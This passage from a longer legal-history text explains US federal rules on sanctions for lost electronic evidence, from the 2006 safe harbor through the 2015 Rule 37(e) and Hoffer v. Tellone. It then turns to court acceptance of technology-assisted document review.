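The rule was therefore most useful to a party that made a real effort to preserve its data and still lost some. The manufacturer might have pulled all its tapes but overlooked a server that automatically deleted a chemist's old messages. *Defining Culpability* (Allman 2006) opens with this point: "Things slip through. That is the point of the safe harbor." Allman was the former BASF lawyer whose model rule the plaintiffs' lawyer Middleton had attacked in 2004.

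Even then the protection was incomplete. The safe harbor covered only sanctions "under these rules," and a federal judge in South Carolina held in 2008 that it did not apply to sanctions under a court's inherent power. Judges could also still order remedies that were not sanctions, such as an extra witness interview to make up for missing e-mail.

Willoughby and Jones found 30 federal decisions that cited the rule between December 2006 and the end of 2009. Three were not about electronic data in civil cases. Among the other 27, they counted at most seven and a half in which the court used the rule to protect someone. The half was a case in which the rule covered deletions made before the party learned of the suit but not those made afterwards. Courts refused the protection in twelve decisions. In one of those cases, a Tennessee hospital had wiped the computer of its retiring chief of medical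 staff long after learning that the contents might matter.

Some of the parties that avoided sanctions probably did not need the rule. A Colorado court refused sanctions over video that a camera system had recorded over within a week, before the plaintiff asked for it. A California court also refused sanctions over vehicle records that the delivery company UPS routinely threw away after 37 days, when it had no notice that anyone wanted them. Neither party seems to have had a duty to keep the records when it lost them.

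Favro (2010), in *Sea Change or Status Quo*, viewed the rule more favourably and thought it was improving how companies managed their records. A count of court decisions could easily miss this effect, since a dispute that a company avoids produces no court opinion. But the rule did not settle the disagreement between the circuits. *Residential Funding* remained the law in New York, and by 2012 the Civil Rules Advisory Committee was telling the Standing Committee that litigants had rarely invoked the safe harbor.

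### *Pension Committee* and *Rimkus*

In January 2010 Scheindlin returned to the subject in *Pension Committee v. Banc of America Securities*, an opinion she subtitled "Zubulake Revisited: Six Years Later". Investors were suing over hedge fund losses, and this time the plaintiffs had lost the data. She sanctioned thirteen of them. According to National Law Review's *Zubulake Revisited*, she found no purposeful destruction, but the investors had been "careless and indifferent" in collecting their records and had not issued written litigation holds in time.

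She defined gross negligence as failing to take even the care that a careless person would take, and held that the lack of a timely written hold met that definition. Under *Residential Funding*, gross negligence could allow jurors to infer that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. A party that never sent a memo telling its staff to keep their files could therefore face an adverse inference instruction even if there was little other evidence of what it had lost.

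Five weeks later Lee Rosenthal, a trial judge in Houston, decided *Rimkus v. Cammarata* (2010). She had led the civil rules committee when it wrote the safe harbor, and by then chaired the Standing Committee. An engineering consultancy was in litigation with two men who had resigned from it, and accused them of deleting e-mails on purpose.

Rosenthal observed that people routinely delete and alter electronic documents. According to the New York Law Journal (2010), she held that a deletion is spoliation only if there was a duty to keep the information, a culpable breach of that duty, and resulting harm. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve information, and what is reasonable depends partly on what is proportionate to the case. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, required bad faith, not just negligence, for an adverse inference.

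She still granted the consultancy an adverse inference instruction, because a reasonable jury could find that the men had destroyed evidence in bad faith. They would have faced the same penalty in New York, but the investors in *Pension Committee* would almost certainly have avoided an adverse inference in Houston, since nobody had shown that they meant to destroy anything.

The Second Circuit rejected part of Scheindlin's approach in July 2012. In *Chin v. Port Authority*, Asian American police officers claimed that the Port Authority had passed them over for promotion because of their race. The agency had issued no litigation hold and had destroyed at least 32 folders of records used in promotion decisions. The trial judge called this negligent but refused an adverse inference, partly because the officers had plenty of other evidence about the candidates' qualifications. The appeals court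 agreed, holding that the lack of a litigation hold is one factor to consider rather than automatic gross negligence, and that a judge may refuse an adverse inference even after finding gross negligence.

*Chin* made New York less strict but did not end its disagreement with Texas. Negligence could still support an adverse inference instruction in the Second Circuit, and companies still had to guess how each judge would weigh the circumstances.

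### How often judges imposed sanctions

Two studies tried to count such cases. Willoughby, Jones and Antine (2010) published the final version of the King & Spalding work in the *Duke Law Journal*, covering written federal opinions before 2010 on requests for sanctions in electronic discovery. Lee (2011) wrote *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases* at the request of the civil rules committee's chair. He searched the electronic docket records of 131,992 civil cases filed in 2007 and 2008 in 19 federal districts for words such as "spoliation" and "adverse inference", then read the docket of every match. He left out prisoners' suits and those of people without lawyers.

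| | Willoughby, Jones and Antine | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Any failing in electronic discovery, including late production | Lost or destroyed evidence of any kind |
| Cases found | 401 | 209 |
| Share of decided requests that judges granted | 57% | 28% (34% for electronic data) |
| Adverse inference instructions | 52 (conference draft) | 14 |
| Dismissals or default judgments | 36 (conference draft) | 1 |

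A draft by King & Spalding lawyers found a steep rise in cases, from 29 in 2004 to 97 in 2009. Judges imposed sanctions in 46 of the 2009 cases. But a count of written opinions favours disputes that a judge found worth writing about, and it doesn't show how many lawsuits had no such dispute. Part of the rise must also reflect the growth of e-mail and electronic discovery.

Lee found a motion about lost evidence in only about one case in 630, and at least four in ten of those motions concerned paper or physical objects. His search surely missed some motions, but he noted that even a tenfold error would mean that only about 1.5 per cent of cases had one. Parties also complain of lost evidence without filing a motion. In the Federal Judicial Center's 2009 survey, 7.7 per cent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 5 per cent of defendants' lawyers in cases with electronic discovery reported a claim that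 someone had lost electronic evidence.

The cases Lee found were unusually contentious. They lasted 649 days on average, compared with 253 for civil cases generally, and 16.5 per cent ended at trial, compared with 0.6 per cent. Judges granted 20 motions about electronic data and denied 38. They imposed some burden, if only an order to pay costs, in 23 electronic cases, and gave an adverse inference instruction in 13 of them. Those 13 were about one in 10,000 of all the cases in the study.

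Judges seldom imposed the harshest sanctions on parties that had only been careless. In the draft by Willoughby and Jones, none of the 36 dismissals and default judgments punished ordinary negligence, and 34 involved wilful conduct. The 52 adverse inference instructions included 34 for intentional conduct or bad faith, three for recklessness, ten for gross negligence (the draft lists ten cases but gives the total as nine) and four for ordinary negligence. Those last four came from Michigan, California and the Virgin Islands, not from the Second Circuit, whose decision in *Residential Funding* worried companies most.

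Even Scheindlin rarely gave the instruction. When she gave it in *Sekisui American Corp. v. Hart* (2013), where a company had deleted the e-mail of the former executive it was suing, she noted that it was only the third time she had done so for lost electronic data in about 4,000 civil cases.

### Why companies might follow the strictest court

Lee did not conclude that companies were wrong to worry. A small chance of a severe penalty can be a good reason for caution, and the dispute is expensive even if the judge refuses sanctions. The average also means less to a large company than to a person who is sued once. A company that faces 600 federal suits a year could expect about one motion over lost evidence from each year's cases, if its cases were typical. When judges ruled on such motions about electronic data, they gave an adverse inference instruction more than one time in five.

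As after *Zubulake V*, a cautious lawyer would tell a national company to follow the strictest court, even if most of its cases were in Texas. A company that keeps too little data may face an adverse inference in New York or California, but no judge will penalise it for keeping too much, although it pays for storage and for lawyers to search the extra material. Lawyers were also cautious on their own account, since judges sanctioned them in seven cases in 2009, compared with two in 2004.

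Published opinions may have made the risk of sanctions look greater than it was. Judges granted more than half the requests in those opinions, but a lawyer reading them would not see the hundreds of cases in which nobody requested sanctions. *Pension Committee*, in which the judge sanctioned thirteen parties at once, was also more memorable than a case that settled quietly.

The evidence that companies behaved this way comes mostly from their own accounts. The advisory committee told the Standing Committee in December 2012 that the split created particular difficulties for organisations operating nationwide, and that many had reported trouble deciding what to keep. A House Judiciary Committee hearing a year earlier had dealt largely with the cost of preservation. Carol Heckman had described her clients similarly in 2004, and companies had an incentive to behave this way. But large defendants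 stood to gain from weaker sanctions, and researchers cannot tell from docket records how much data a company kept out of fear. Comparing businesses that operated only in Texas with similar ones that could also be sued in New York would have tested the claim more directly.

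## The 2015 amendments: a second rule on lost data and a limit on discovery

In May 2010, four months after *Pension Committee*, the civil rules committee brought about 200 judges, lawyers and academics to Duke University's law school in North Carolina. They spent two days discussing how well federal civil lawsuits were working, with more than 40 papers and 25 sets of data to consider. According to *New Rules, New Opportunities* (2015), an article that explained the resulting amendments to judges and lawyers, most participants thought the system worked reasonably well and did not want to redesign it from scratch. They wanted more cooperation between lawyers, discovery more proportionate to the case, judges who took charge earlier, and a new rule on lost electronic data.

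The conference's panel on electronic discovery asked for a rule that would fix when the duty to preserve begins, what it covers, how long it lasts, and what happens to a party that breaches it. Companies had wanted that kind of certainty since at least 2004. The committee tried to write such a rule but kept only the part on sanctions. It could not find a starting point for the duty that would be fair across the variety of federal cases, and the duty's scope and duration depended too much on the facts. Carol Hansen Posegate had predicted this difficulty at Fordham.

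The subcommittee on lost data consulted judges, lawyers and technical specialists in Dallas in September 2011. According to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2012), the subcommittee held eight conference calls in the second half of 2012, and the full committee voted that November to seek publication of a draft. The Standing Committee raised further points in January 2013, approved a substantially revised version in June, and published it in August, along with a package on discovery and case management that a separate subcommittee had written. Publication came 39 months after the Duke conference. The amendments took effect 28 months later, the same interval as for the 2006 amendments.

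### The evidence that companies kept too much

The committee's main evidence that fear of sanctions made companies keep too much data was a survey that a business group paid for. In spring 2011 the Civil Justice Reform Group, formed and run by the general counsel of Fortune 100 companies, commissioned William Hubbard, a law professor at the University of Chicago, to measure the cost of preservation. *Preliminary Report on the Preservation Costs Survey of Major Companies* (Hubbard 2011) gave the rulemakers early results in time for the Dallas meeting, and *Preservation Costs Survey* (Hubbard 2014) reported on 128 companies. The group paid Hubbard and recruited participants, with help from bodies such as the National Association of Manufacturers, but it did not control the questions or see the answers.

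Hubbard estimated that preservation cost the largest companies, those with more than 100,000 employees, over $40 million a year each. A little over $2 million of this went to specialist staff and software, and the rest was the time ordinary employees spent complying with litigation holds. Nobody records that time, so Hubbard multiplied the number of lawsuits by the number of employees on hold, the time each was likely to spend, and the value of an hour. His estimate of the lost time is therefore proportional to the hours he assumed. Spread over the workforce, $40 million is roughly $400 a person or less. At the smallest companies, the lost time came to about $12,000 a year per company.

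He also found that 5 per cent of legal disputes produced more than half of all hold notices, and that companies collected and reviewed just under half of the data they preserved. He concluded that companies could safely keep less.

These figures include the cost of keeping evidence that a company would have to preserve under any rule. Hubbard did not calculate how much of the $40 million came from fear of sanctions, and relied on what companies told him about its effect. The unreviewed half does not prove that companies kept too much, because a company must decide what to keep before it knows what the other side will ask for. Companies also chose whether to take part, and those that found preservation expensive had more reason to do so. Hubbard acknowledged that he could not guarantee a representative sample, though he noted that the three phases of his research gave consistent results.

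There was little other evidence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had interviewed eight companies but, as Hubbard noted, could not quantify preservation costs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014), which argues for business interests, described the committee's record as "replete with anecdotes" but short of aggregate data until Hubbard's survey appeared. The drug company Allergan supplied one of the better anecdotes. It had spent more than $275,000 preserving and collecting about ten million documents for a product liability trial, and needed to produce four thousand.

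One commenter doubted that changing the penalties would lead companies to keep less. Regulators also require companies to keep records, the commenter argued, and "lawyers do not think like criminals", who might weigh the punishment instead of the obligation, which the new rule would not change. This probably underrates the effect of penalties, since lawyers do advise clients about risk. But the committee's reasoning did have a gap, because nobody had shown how much less a company would keep if the worst penalty for carelessness disappeared.

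### More than two thousand comments

The public had until February 2014 to respond. The committee received 2,345 written comments and heard more than 120 witnesses in Washington, Phoenix and Dallas. The 2004 draft had drawn 180 written comments and 74 witnesses.

Under the published draft, a judge could impose sanctions if a party had lost evidence wilfully or in bad faith and the loss had caused substantial prejudice, meaning serious harm to the other side's case. A judge could also impose them without finding such fault if the loss had left the other side with no meaningful way to litigate. Company lawyers generally supported the draft but repeatedly asked for two changes. They wanted "willful or bad faith" to become "willful and bad faith", because some courts counted any deliberate deletion as wilful, even the automatic deletion of old e-mail. They also wanted the second ground removed,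 because they thought it would make the fault requirement ineffective. Plaintiffs' lawyers replied, just as often, that the threat of an adverse inference kept companies honest.

Scheindlin also wrote in, agreeing that the circuits were in disarray and that a single federal standard was desirable, but she thought this draft would create new problems without solving the old ones. Judge Paul Grimm, who chaired the drafting subcommittee, conceded that the draft was "not the best that we can do", and the subcommittee rewrote it.

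| | Draft of August 2013 | Version adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Anything open to discovery | Electronically stored information only |
| First response to a loss | Curative measures or sanctions | Restore or replace the information |
| Fault needed for the harshest penalties | Wilfulness or bad faith | Intent to deprive the other side of the evidence |
| Harshest penalties without that fault | Allowed if the harm was irreparable | Not allowed |
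| Factors for the judge to weigh | Listed in the rule | Discussed in the Committee Note |

Confining the rule to electronic data allowed the committee to drop the exception for irreparable harm without deciding how courts should treat lost physical evidence. A single lost object can ruin a case, as when General Motors could no longer examine the car at the centre of a lawsuit. Electronic data usually exists in several places, so losing one copy is less likely to ruin a case.

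The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2014) recognised in its May report that these changes were substantial, but decided unanimously not to publish the rule for a second round of public comment, which would probably have delayed it until December 2016. The redraft had appeared in the papers for the committee's April meeting and prompted a few more comments, including a letter from four United States senators. The amendments passed the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court without a dissenting vote, and took effect on 1 December 2015.

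### How the 2015 Rule 37(e) works

The rule leads a judge through a series of questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Should the party have kept the data for this lawsuit? | Go on | Stop |
| Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps? | Go on | Stop |
| Can other discovery restore or replace the data? | Order that discovery and stop | Go on |
| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | Order measures to cure the harm | No curative measures |
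| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | The harshest penalties are available | They are not |

Suppose that in spring 2016 the weedkiller manufacturer's sales manager and a company chemist texted each other about damaged wheat. On 1 March 2017 the farmer's lawyer threatens to sue, and later asks for the messages, which are no longer on the manager's phone.

If the phone deleted messages automatically after thirty days, they were gone by the summer of 2016. Unless the company already had reason to expect a suit, it had no duty to keep them, and the inquiry ends. The 2015 rule relies on the duty to preserve that judges had already developed and did not create a new one.

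Now suppose the messages survived until March 2017. The company tells its staff to keep everything about wheat, turns off automatic deletion and arranges to copy the phones of the people involved, but a flood destroys the manager's phone before it can be copied. The company has probably taken reasonable steps. In the Committee Note, the rulemakers wrote that the rule does not require perfection and told judges to consider a party's resources and experience with lawsuits. A farmer who lost messages by replacing an old phone might therefore get more leeway than the manufacturer. But in *Shaffer v. Gaither*, a 2016 case in North Carolina, the court held that a party had not taken reasonable steps because it had not printed or copied the relevant texts or set the phone aside.

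If the company forgot about phones and the manager traded one in, the judge must next consider whether the messages can be found elsewhere. The chemist may still have the whole conversation, and the judge can order the company to produce it, which settles the matter. Joseph's article *Rule 37(e)* notes that, oddly, a manager who deliberately deletes the messages but forgets that the chemist has copies exposes the company to no penalty under this rule, because nothing is lost. The judge would have to use other powers, such as the power to punish a false answer to a discovery request.

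If both phones are gone, the judge asks how much the loss matters. It may matter little if e-mails cover the same events. If the messages were the only record of what the company knew that spring, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might bar the manager from giving a self-serving account of the messages, or let anyone who read them testify about their contents, as the court did in *Shaffer*. The rule lets the judge decide which side must prove the harm.

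The judge may also let jurors hear that the messages are missing and tell them to consider that with the other evidence. But without a finding of intent, the judge may not tell them they can infer that the messages were bad for the company. Jurors could easily draw that inference on their own. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of the first decisions, calls letting jurors hear about the loss a "slippery slope". One judge, in a lawsuit over airline baggage fees, excluded such evidence because it would have turned the trial into one about discovery practices.

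Finally, suppose the manager deleted the conversation the day after the lawyer's letter arrived and told the chemist to do the same. If the judge finds an "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation", the judge may presume that the messages were unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must do so, or decide the case against the company. These penalties do not require separate proof of harm, but the judge need not impose them, and the rulemakers advised restraint if a milder remedy would do. In a 2016 California case, the court held a company responsible for texts its employees had deleted because the employees shared an intent to keep them from the other side.

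Deleting something on purpose is not enough, since a manager who wipes a phone before selling it may only want to protect family photographs. The 2017 review suggests that the rule might even have barred the instruction in *Zubulake V*, where Scheindlin relied on the finding that employees had wilfully deleted e-mails.

The rule did not cover paper. If the manager had printed the messages and carelessly thrown the printout away, the judge would apply the circuit's older law, which in New York still allowed an adverse inference for negligence. In 2016, a New York court had to analyse lost paper and lost electronic files separately in the same case, and reached conflicting results. A committee member or chair had said in April 2014 that the committee could think seriously about extending the rule if it worked for electronic data.

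### Judges who missed the rule

The 2017 review found about 100 trial court opinions and four appellate ones that mentioned or applied the new rule. It found more than 60 decisions that ignored the rule, often without explanation, including some by the appeals courts of the Third, Fourth and Tenth Circuits. A California judge imposed an adverse inference in December 2016 without finding the intent that the rule required. Some judges may have followed lawyers who cited the cases they knew.

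Other judges knew the rule and looked for ways around it. The 2006 safe harbor had left judges their inherent power. In 2015 the committee meant to stop them from relying on it, but said so only in the Committee Note, which courts treat as persuasive rather than binding. In January 2016 James Francis, a judge in New York, held that inherent power remained available against bad-faith conduct that the rule did not cover.

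### Whether sanctions became rarer

The most quoted figure comes from Logikcull, a company that sells e-discovery software. Its *The End of Sanctions?* reported that sanctions for lost evidence had fallen 35 per cent from their 2014 peak, and that judges had denied 76 per cent of motions under the new rule wholly or in part. A further Logikcull summary reported that judges had denied 80 per cent of motions for the harshest penalties wholly or in part, and 68 per cent outright. Such a company gains, if anything, when customers fear sanctions, so the reported fall is not obviously self-serving.

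The comparison is still weak. It starts from the peak year, which makes any later year look low. Logikcull also cites yearly counts by the law firm Gibson Dunn, in which the share of successful motions reached 63 per cent in 2014 and then began to decline. The rule took effect only in December 2015, so something else may have started the decline. A high rate of refusal also does not show that the rule changed much, because judges under the old law had granted only 34 per cent of the decided motions over lost electronic data in Lee's docket study.

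The 2015 rule was likely to reduce the number of adverse inference instructions, though by how much is uncertain. In the King & Spalding lawyers' draft count, about 17 of the 52 instructions before 2010, or about a third, rested on recklessness or some degree of negligence. The rule would have barred those and perhaps a few of the others. Its purpose was to stop companies from keeping too much data. These counts don't measure whether companies stopped, but a repeat of Hubbard's survey might.

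### Hoffer v. Tellone

The rule should have mattered most in New York, because the committee had named *Residential Funding*, the Second Circuit's decision allowing an adverse inference for negligence, as an example of what it was rejecting. Yet the Second Circuit continued to mention or use the old test for lost electronic data, including in published decisions in 2018 and 2023. The court settled whether that test still applied in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025).

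Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force when they arrested him in November 2016. Officer Trevor Goff fired a taser at him twice. Each use should have produced a video, but Goff testified that the first video had "somehow been overwritten". The taser's log showed only one use during the arrest. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the police station another officer held up a USB drive and said, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did." Hoffer asked for an adverse inference instruction.

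The trial judge refused. He doubted that a first video had ever existed, and thought the officers were unlikely to have tried to hide one when they admitted using the taser twice. But he let Hoffer's lawyer raise the missing video in closing argument. After two days the jurors could not agree about two of the officers, but the next day they found for all the officers.

In February 2025 the appeals court upheld the refusal. It held that neither negligence nor knowing conduct is enough for the harshest penalties, and that its decisions since 2015 were mistaken if they suggested otherwise. A party must prove intent to deprive, but only on the balance of probabilities, not by the stricter "clear and convincing" standard that some New York judges had used. The judge may decide the question of intent or leave it to the jury. The court kept the older test for non-electronic evidence.

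Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*, a law firm note, describes the decision as the Second Circuit's first comprehensive analysis of spoliation since the amendment. By then the appeals courts for the Sixth (2016), Eighth (2018), Fourth (2022), Eleventh (2023), Fifth and Ninth Circuits (both 2024) had all required intent to deprive. Trial judges in New York soon followed *Hoffer*. For example, the Eastern District of New York's *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025) cites it on the judge's power to find the facts.

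It thus took the circuits more than nine years after the rule came into force to largely agree on the standard. Hoffer's case also shows that the standard can hurt people who sue the police, because they seldom have direct proof of why a video is missing. Hoffer might have lost under the old test too, since there was doubt that the video existed, but an instruction would have given him a better chance with a divided jury.

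### Proportionality moves into the definition of discovery

The other main change affected every civil case, whether or not anyone had lost data. The committee took the proportionality test, which dated from 1983, out of a list of limits and put it into Rule 26(b)(1), which defines what a party may ask for. Information must now be relevant to a claim or defence "and proportional to the needs of the case". The rule lists six considerations:

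- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy
- the parties' relative access to the relevant information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

Suppose the farmer claims $200,000 and asks for ten years of e-mail from thirty employees, which would cost $150,000 to search. The amount in controversy weighs against the request, but the manufacturer's resources and its sole possession of the test results support it. A judge might limit the search to the e-mail of the five employees who ran the wheat trials.

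The judge could have made the same order in 2014, but plaintiffs' lawyers feared what companies would do before a dispute reached a judge. If disproportionate material is outside the scope of discovery, a company might decide privately that a request goes too far, withhold documents and leave the other side to argue for them. The lawyers also feared that modest claims about important rights, such as a single worker's discrimination suit, would seem too small to justify much discovery.

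In response, the committee revised the draft to list the importance of the issues before the amount of money at stake, and borrowed the factor on relative access from Utah's state rules. It explained in the Committee Note that the person requesting documents does not have to prove that the request is proportional, and that a company may not refuse with a stock objection. A companion change to Rule 34 addresses the fear of secret withholding more directly. A party that objects must now state whether it is withholding anything, but if it limits its search, it need only describe the limits.

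The committee also deleted a sentence that allowed discovery "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Rulemakers had added it in 1946 to stop witnesses from refusing to answer relevant questions just because the answers would be inadmissible at trial. Lawyers had come to quote it as if it defined the scope of discovery, and the committee thought that scope was much too broad.

The committee withdrew four other proposals after objections. They would have cut the normal limit on depositions, the interviews of witnesses under oath, from ten a side to five, and the time limit for each from seven hours to six. They would also have cut the limit on written questions from 25 to 15 and introduced a limit of 25 on requests to admit facts. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected fiercely, and so did some defence lawyers. Others pointed out that written questions are the cheapest form of discovery,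 and often the only kind that people without lawyers can afford.

The two sides disagreed about whether discovery was out of proportion at all, and each could cite a survey. In the Federal Judicial Center's 2009 survey, more than half the lawyers were content with the cost of discovery, and a quarter thought it too high for their client's stakes. Surveys by lawyers' associations found more dissatisfaction. In the American Bar Association's litigation section, 78 per cent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 91 per cent of defence lawyers thought costs were out of proportion in small cases. The Center's figures are the better guide to the typical lawsuit, because it asked each lawyer about one particular closed case, while the associations asked for general impressions, which expensive and bitter cases probably dominate. A quarter is still a lot, however, and in the associations' surveys between 61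 and 76 per cent of respondents agreed that judges did not enforce the limits already in the rules.

That last finding makes it hard to predict the effect of moving the test. If judges had neglected it for thirty years in one paragraph of the rule, they might neglect it in another. *New Rules, New Opportunities* also concedes that the amendments would have no effect unless judges and lawyers changed their behaviour.

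We largely don't know how costs changed afterwards, because the Bolch Judicial Institute's 2019 survey drew too few replies for a comparison with 2009. Changes in access to evidence are even harder to measure. A court opinion may record that a judge refused a request, but nobody records the requests that lawyers narrowed or never made, or the cases they turned down because the documents seemed out of reach.

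### Whether the process favoured companies

Critics had complained about business influence before the first draft existed. In *Politics and Civil Procedure Rulemaking*, written for the Duke conference, Carrington (2010), a former reporter of the civil rules committee, argued that American law relies on private lawsuits to do much of the work that government agencies might otherwise do. Companies therefore have a motive to limit discovery both to save money and to avoid losing cases when it exposes the facts. He also argued that, since the election of 1980, business interests had secured the appointment of a controlling majority of Supreme Court justices and federal judges. If so, this would affect the rules too, because the Chief Justice appoints the committee's members and judges hold most of the seats.

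During the comment period, Nicholas Wooten complained to the committee that every "tort-reform" group in the country, meaning groups that want to limit injury suits, was urging its members to write in. The law professor Stephen Burbank warned that rulemaking differs from legislation only if reason and data count for more than "interest group talking points, self-serving assertions or cosmic anecdotes". Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, reminded the committee that frustrated interests could go to Congress instead.

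But both sides campaigned. One lawyer reported getting seventy e-mails from colleagues about the proposals. John Griffin, who belonged to both plaintiffs' and defence groups, had heard from both and told the committee that "this is not an election for people to get their votes in". Cooper, the committee's reporter, seems to have agreed. He tallied one batch of about a hundred comments as votes to "illustrate the waste" of doing so, then summarised only comments that added something.

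The outcomes are a better test of influence than the number of letters.

| Question | Who wanted what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits on depositions and written questions | Plaintiffs' lawyers and some defence lawyers opposed them | Withdrawn |
| A fixed date on which the duty to preserve begins | Company lawyers wanted one | Refused |
| Harsh penalties without fault if the harm is irreparable | Company lawyers opposed them | Removed |
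| Adverse inference for carelessness | Plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to keep it | Ended for electronic data |
| Proportionality in the definition of discovery | Plaintiffs' lawyers opposed it | Adopted with changes |

Company lawyers did not get everything they asked for, but they came out ahead, because the main changes that survived made it harder to obtain evidence or to have an opponent punished for losing it. A committee that weighed the arguments fairly might have reached the same result, since ordinary people lose data too. The law firm Ballard Spahr pointed out that plaintiffs who delete social media posts now risk sanctions themselves. The evidence was more one-sided than the votes, because companies could commission a survey of what preservation cost them, while nobody put a comparable figure on what lost evidence cost the people who sued them.

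The Duke conference also led the committee and the National Employment Lawyers Association to assemble a team split evenly between lawyers for employees and lawyers for employers. The team drew up a standard list of the information that each side in an individual employment case should hand over at the outset. Many judges adopted the list without any change to the national rules.

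## Computer-assisted document review: a technology left to the courts

The 2015 amendments limited what a party could request, but the opposing party still had to search its own files for whatever could be requested. Since 2012 judges have let parties do much of this searching with machine learning. The rulemakers have never written a rule about it and have commented only in passing. In the note explaining Evidence Rule 502, they suggested that a party might show reasonable care by using analytical software to screen for privileged documents. In the 2015 Committee Note on proportionality, they encouraged courts and parties to consider computer searches as these became reliable.

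### The cost of reading

In 2012, RAND Corporation researchers examined 57 large document productions by eight companies and found that lawyers' review took about 73 cents of every dollar spent. Processing the files took 19 cents and collecting them took 8. Eight very large companies are not a representative sample of litigants, but the pattern is plausible, since faster computers do little to speed up a lawyer reading e-mail.

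Most lawyers used keyword searches to reduce the number of documents they had to read. These searches often match too many documents. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, cited a case in which the word "training" alone matched 165,208. They also miss many relevant ones. In an experiment published in 1985, skilled searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a train accident near San Francisco and believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20 per cent.

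### How the software sorts documents

In technology-assisted review, lawyers who know the case read a few thousand documents, called the seed set, and label each one relevant or irrelevant. The software identifies which words and combinations of words separate the two groups, and gives every unread document a score, often from 0 to 100. The lawyers then check a batch of its predictions and correct the mistakes, and the software recalculates the scores. They repeat this until the predictions change little between rounds. They then choose a cut-off score, read the documents above it, and check a random sample of those below. E-mail spam filters sort messages in much the same way.

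A later version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. Cormack and Grossman (2015) refined it in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. The lawyers can begin with a short description or a single relevant document. The software keeps showing them the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant, and adjusts to each decision, until they have found substantially all the relevant documents.

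Two numbers describe how well a search worked. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. Neither number means much alone, since a search that selects everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

### *Da Silva Moore*

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, published an article urging lawyers to use this software in suitable cases. He observed that many seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve it, and four months later he approved it himself.

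Five women had accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of discriminating against female employees. MSL had about three million e-mails to search. Both sides accepted the software but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to read only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000, or $5 each. At that price, reading all three million would have cost $15 million. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke" because nobody could know where to stop before seeing the results.

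The plan he approved began with a random sample of 2,399 documents. Senior lawyers labelled these, along with others they had found by keyword, including about 4,000 from the plaintiffs' own search terms. Seven rounds of correction followed, with at least 500 documents in each. At the end MSL would read another 2,399 documents drawn at random from those the software had rejected. It also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it read along the way, relevant or not.

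The plaintiffs still objected. They argued that MSL's lawyers had to certify their production as complete, and that software gave them cover for not doing so. Peck replied that the rules require a reasonable and proportionate response, and that no lawyer with three million e-mails could honestly promise more. The plaintiffs also invoked Evidence Rule 702, which keeps unreliable expert testimony from jurors. He held that it did not apply, because each e-mail would be admissible or not on its own merits, however MSL had found it. (Output from an AI system that a party offers as evidence in itself raises a different problem.)

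Their best objection was that the plan did not specify how many relevant documents the software could miss. Peck thought it was too early to set that number, because a single highly damaging e-mail among the rejected documents might require retraining the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. The district judge upheld his rulings that April.

### The comparison with human reviewers

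Peck justified the software partly by its results. He relied heavily on *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), a comparative study by a lawyer and a computer scientist. The data came from a 2009 exercise run under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Research teams received 836,165 e-mails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and seven invented requests for documents on subjects such as shredding and fantasy football.

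Grossman and Cormack compared two teams' results on a total of five requests with the work of the law students and professional reviewers who had labelled samples of about 7,000 documents per request for the organisers. They used the samples to project how the students and reviewers would have done on the whole collection. A senior lawyer for each request had ruled on the labels that any team disputed, and these rulings and the undisputed labels served as the answer key.

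| Average over five requests | Teams using software | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection that people read | 1.9% | All of it (projected) |

The difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. Results also varied by request. The human reviewers did as well as the software on fantasy football but found only a quarter of the relevant documents on Enron's financial forecasts. Many of their misses were plain mistakes, as when one professional reviewer marked as irrelevant an e-mail whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

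Critics complained that courts read too much into this study. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of eleven teams that they thought most likely to beat human reviewers. They disclosed this, and their title claims only that the software "can" do better, but a lawyer buying a product would want to know how the average team did. The teams could also consult the senior lawyer who later ruled on their appeals, though the human reviewers had more detailed written guidance.

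Judges were also learning about the technology from a small circle of enthusiasts who knew each other. Cormack's university, Waterloo, handled four of the five requests. Peck had commented on a draft of the article, as had Paul Grimm, who later led the drafting of the 2015 rule on lost data. These connections don't make the numbers wrong.

The critics later ran their own test and reported that lawyers who reread the software's selections raised precision from 81 to 96 per cent with little loss of recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021) recalculated the figures in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, a reply whose title quotes the claim it disputes. They put precision after rereading at 89 per cent and found that recall had dropped from 75 to 72 per cent, because the lawyers had removed some relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones. Neither analysis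 compares the software with people who read every document.

### Checking a review

Suppose the weedkiller manufacturer has 1,000,000 e-mails. The software selects 60,000, and the company's lawyers read them all and find that 40,000 are relevant. Precision is 40,000 divided by 60,000, or 67 per cent.

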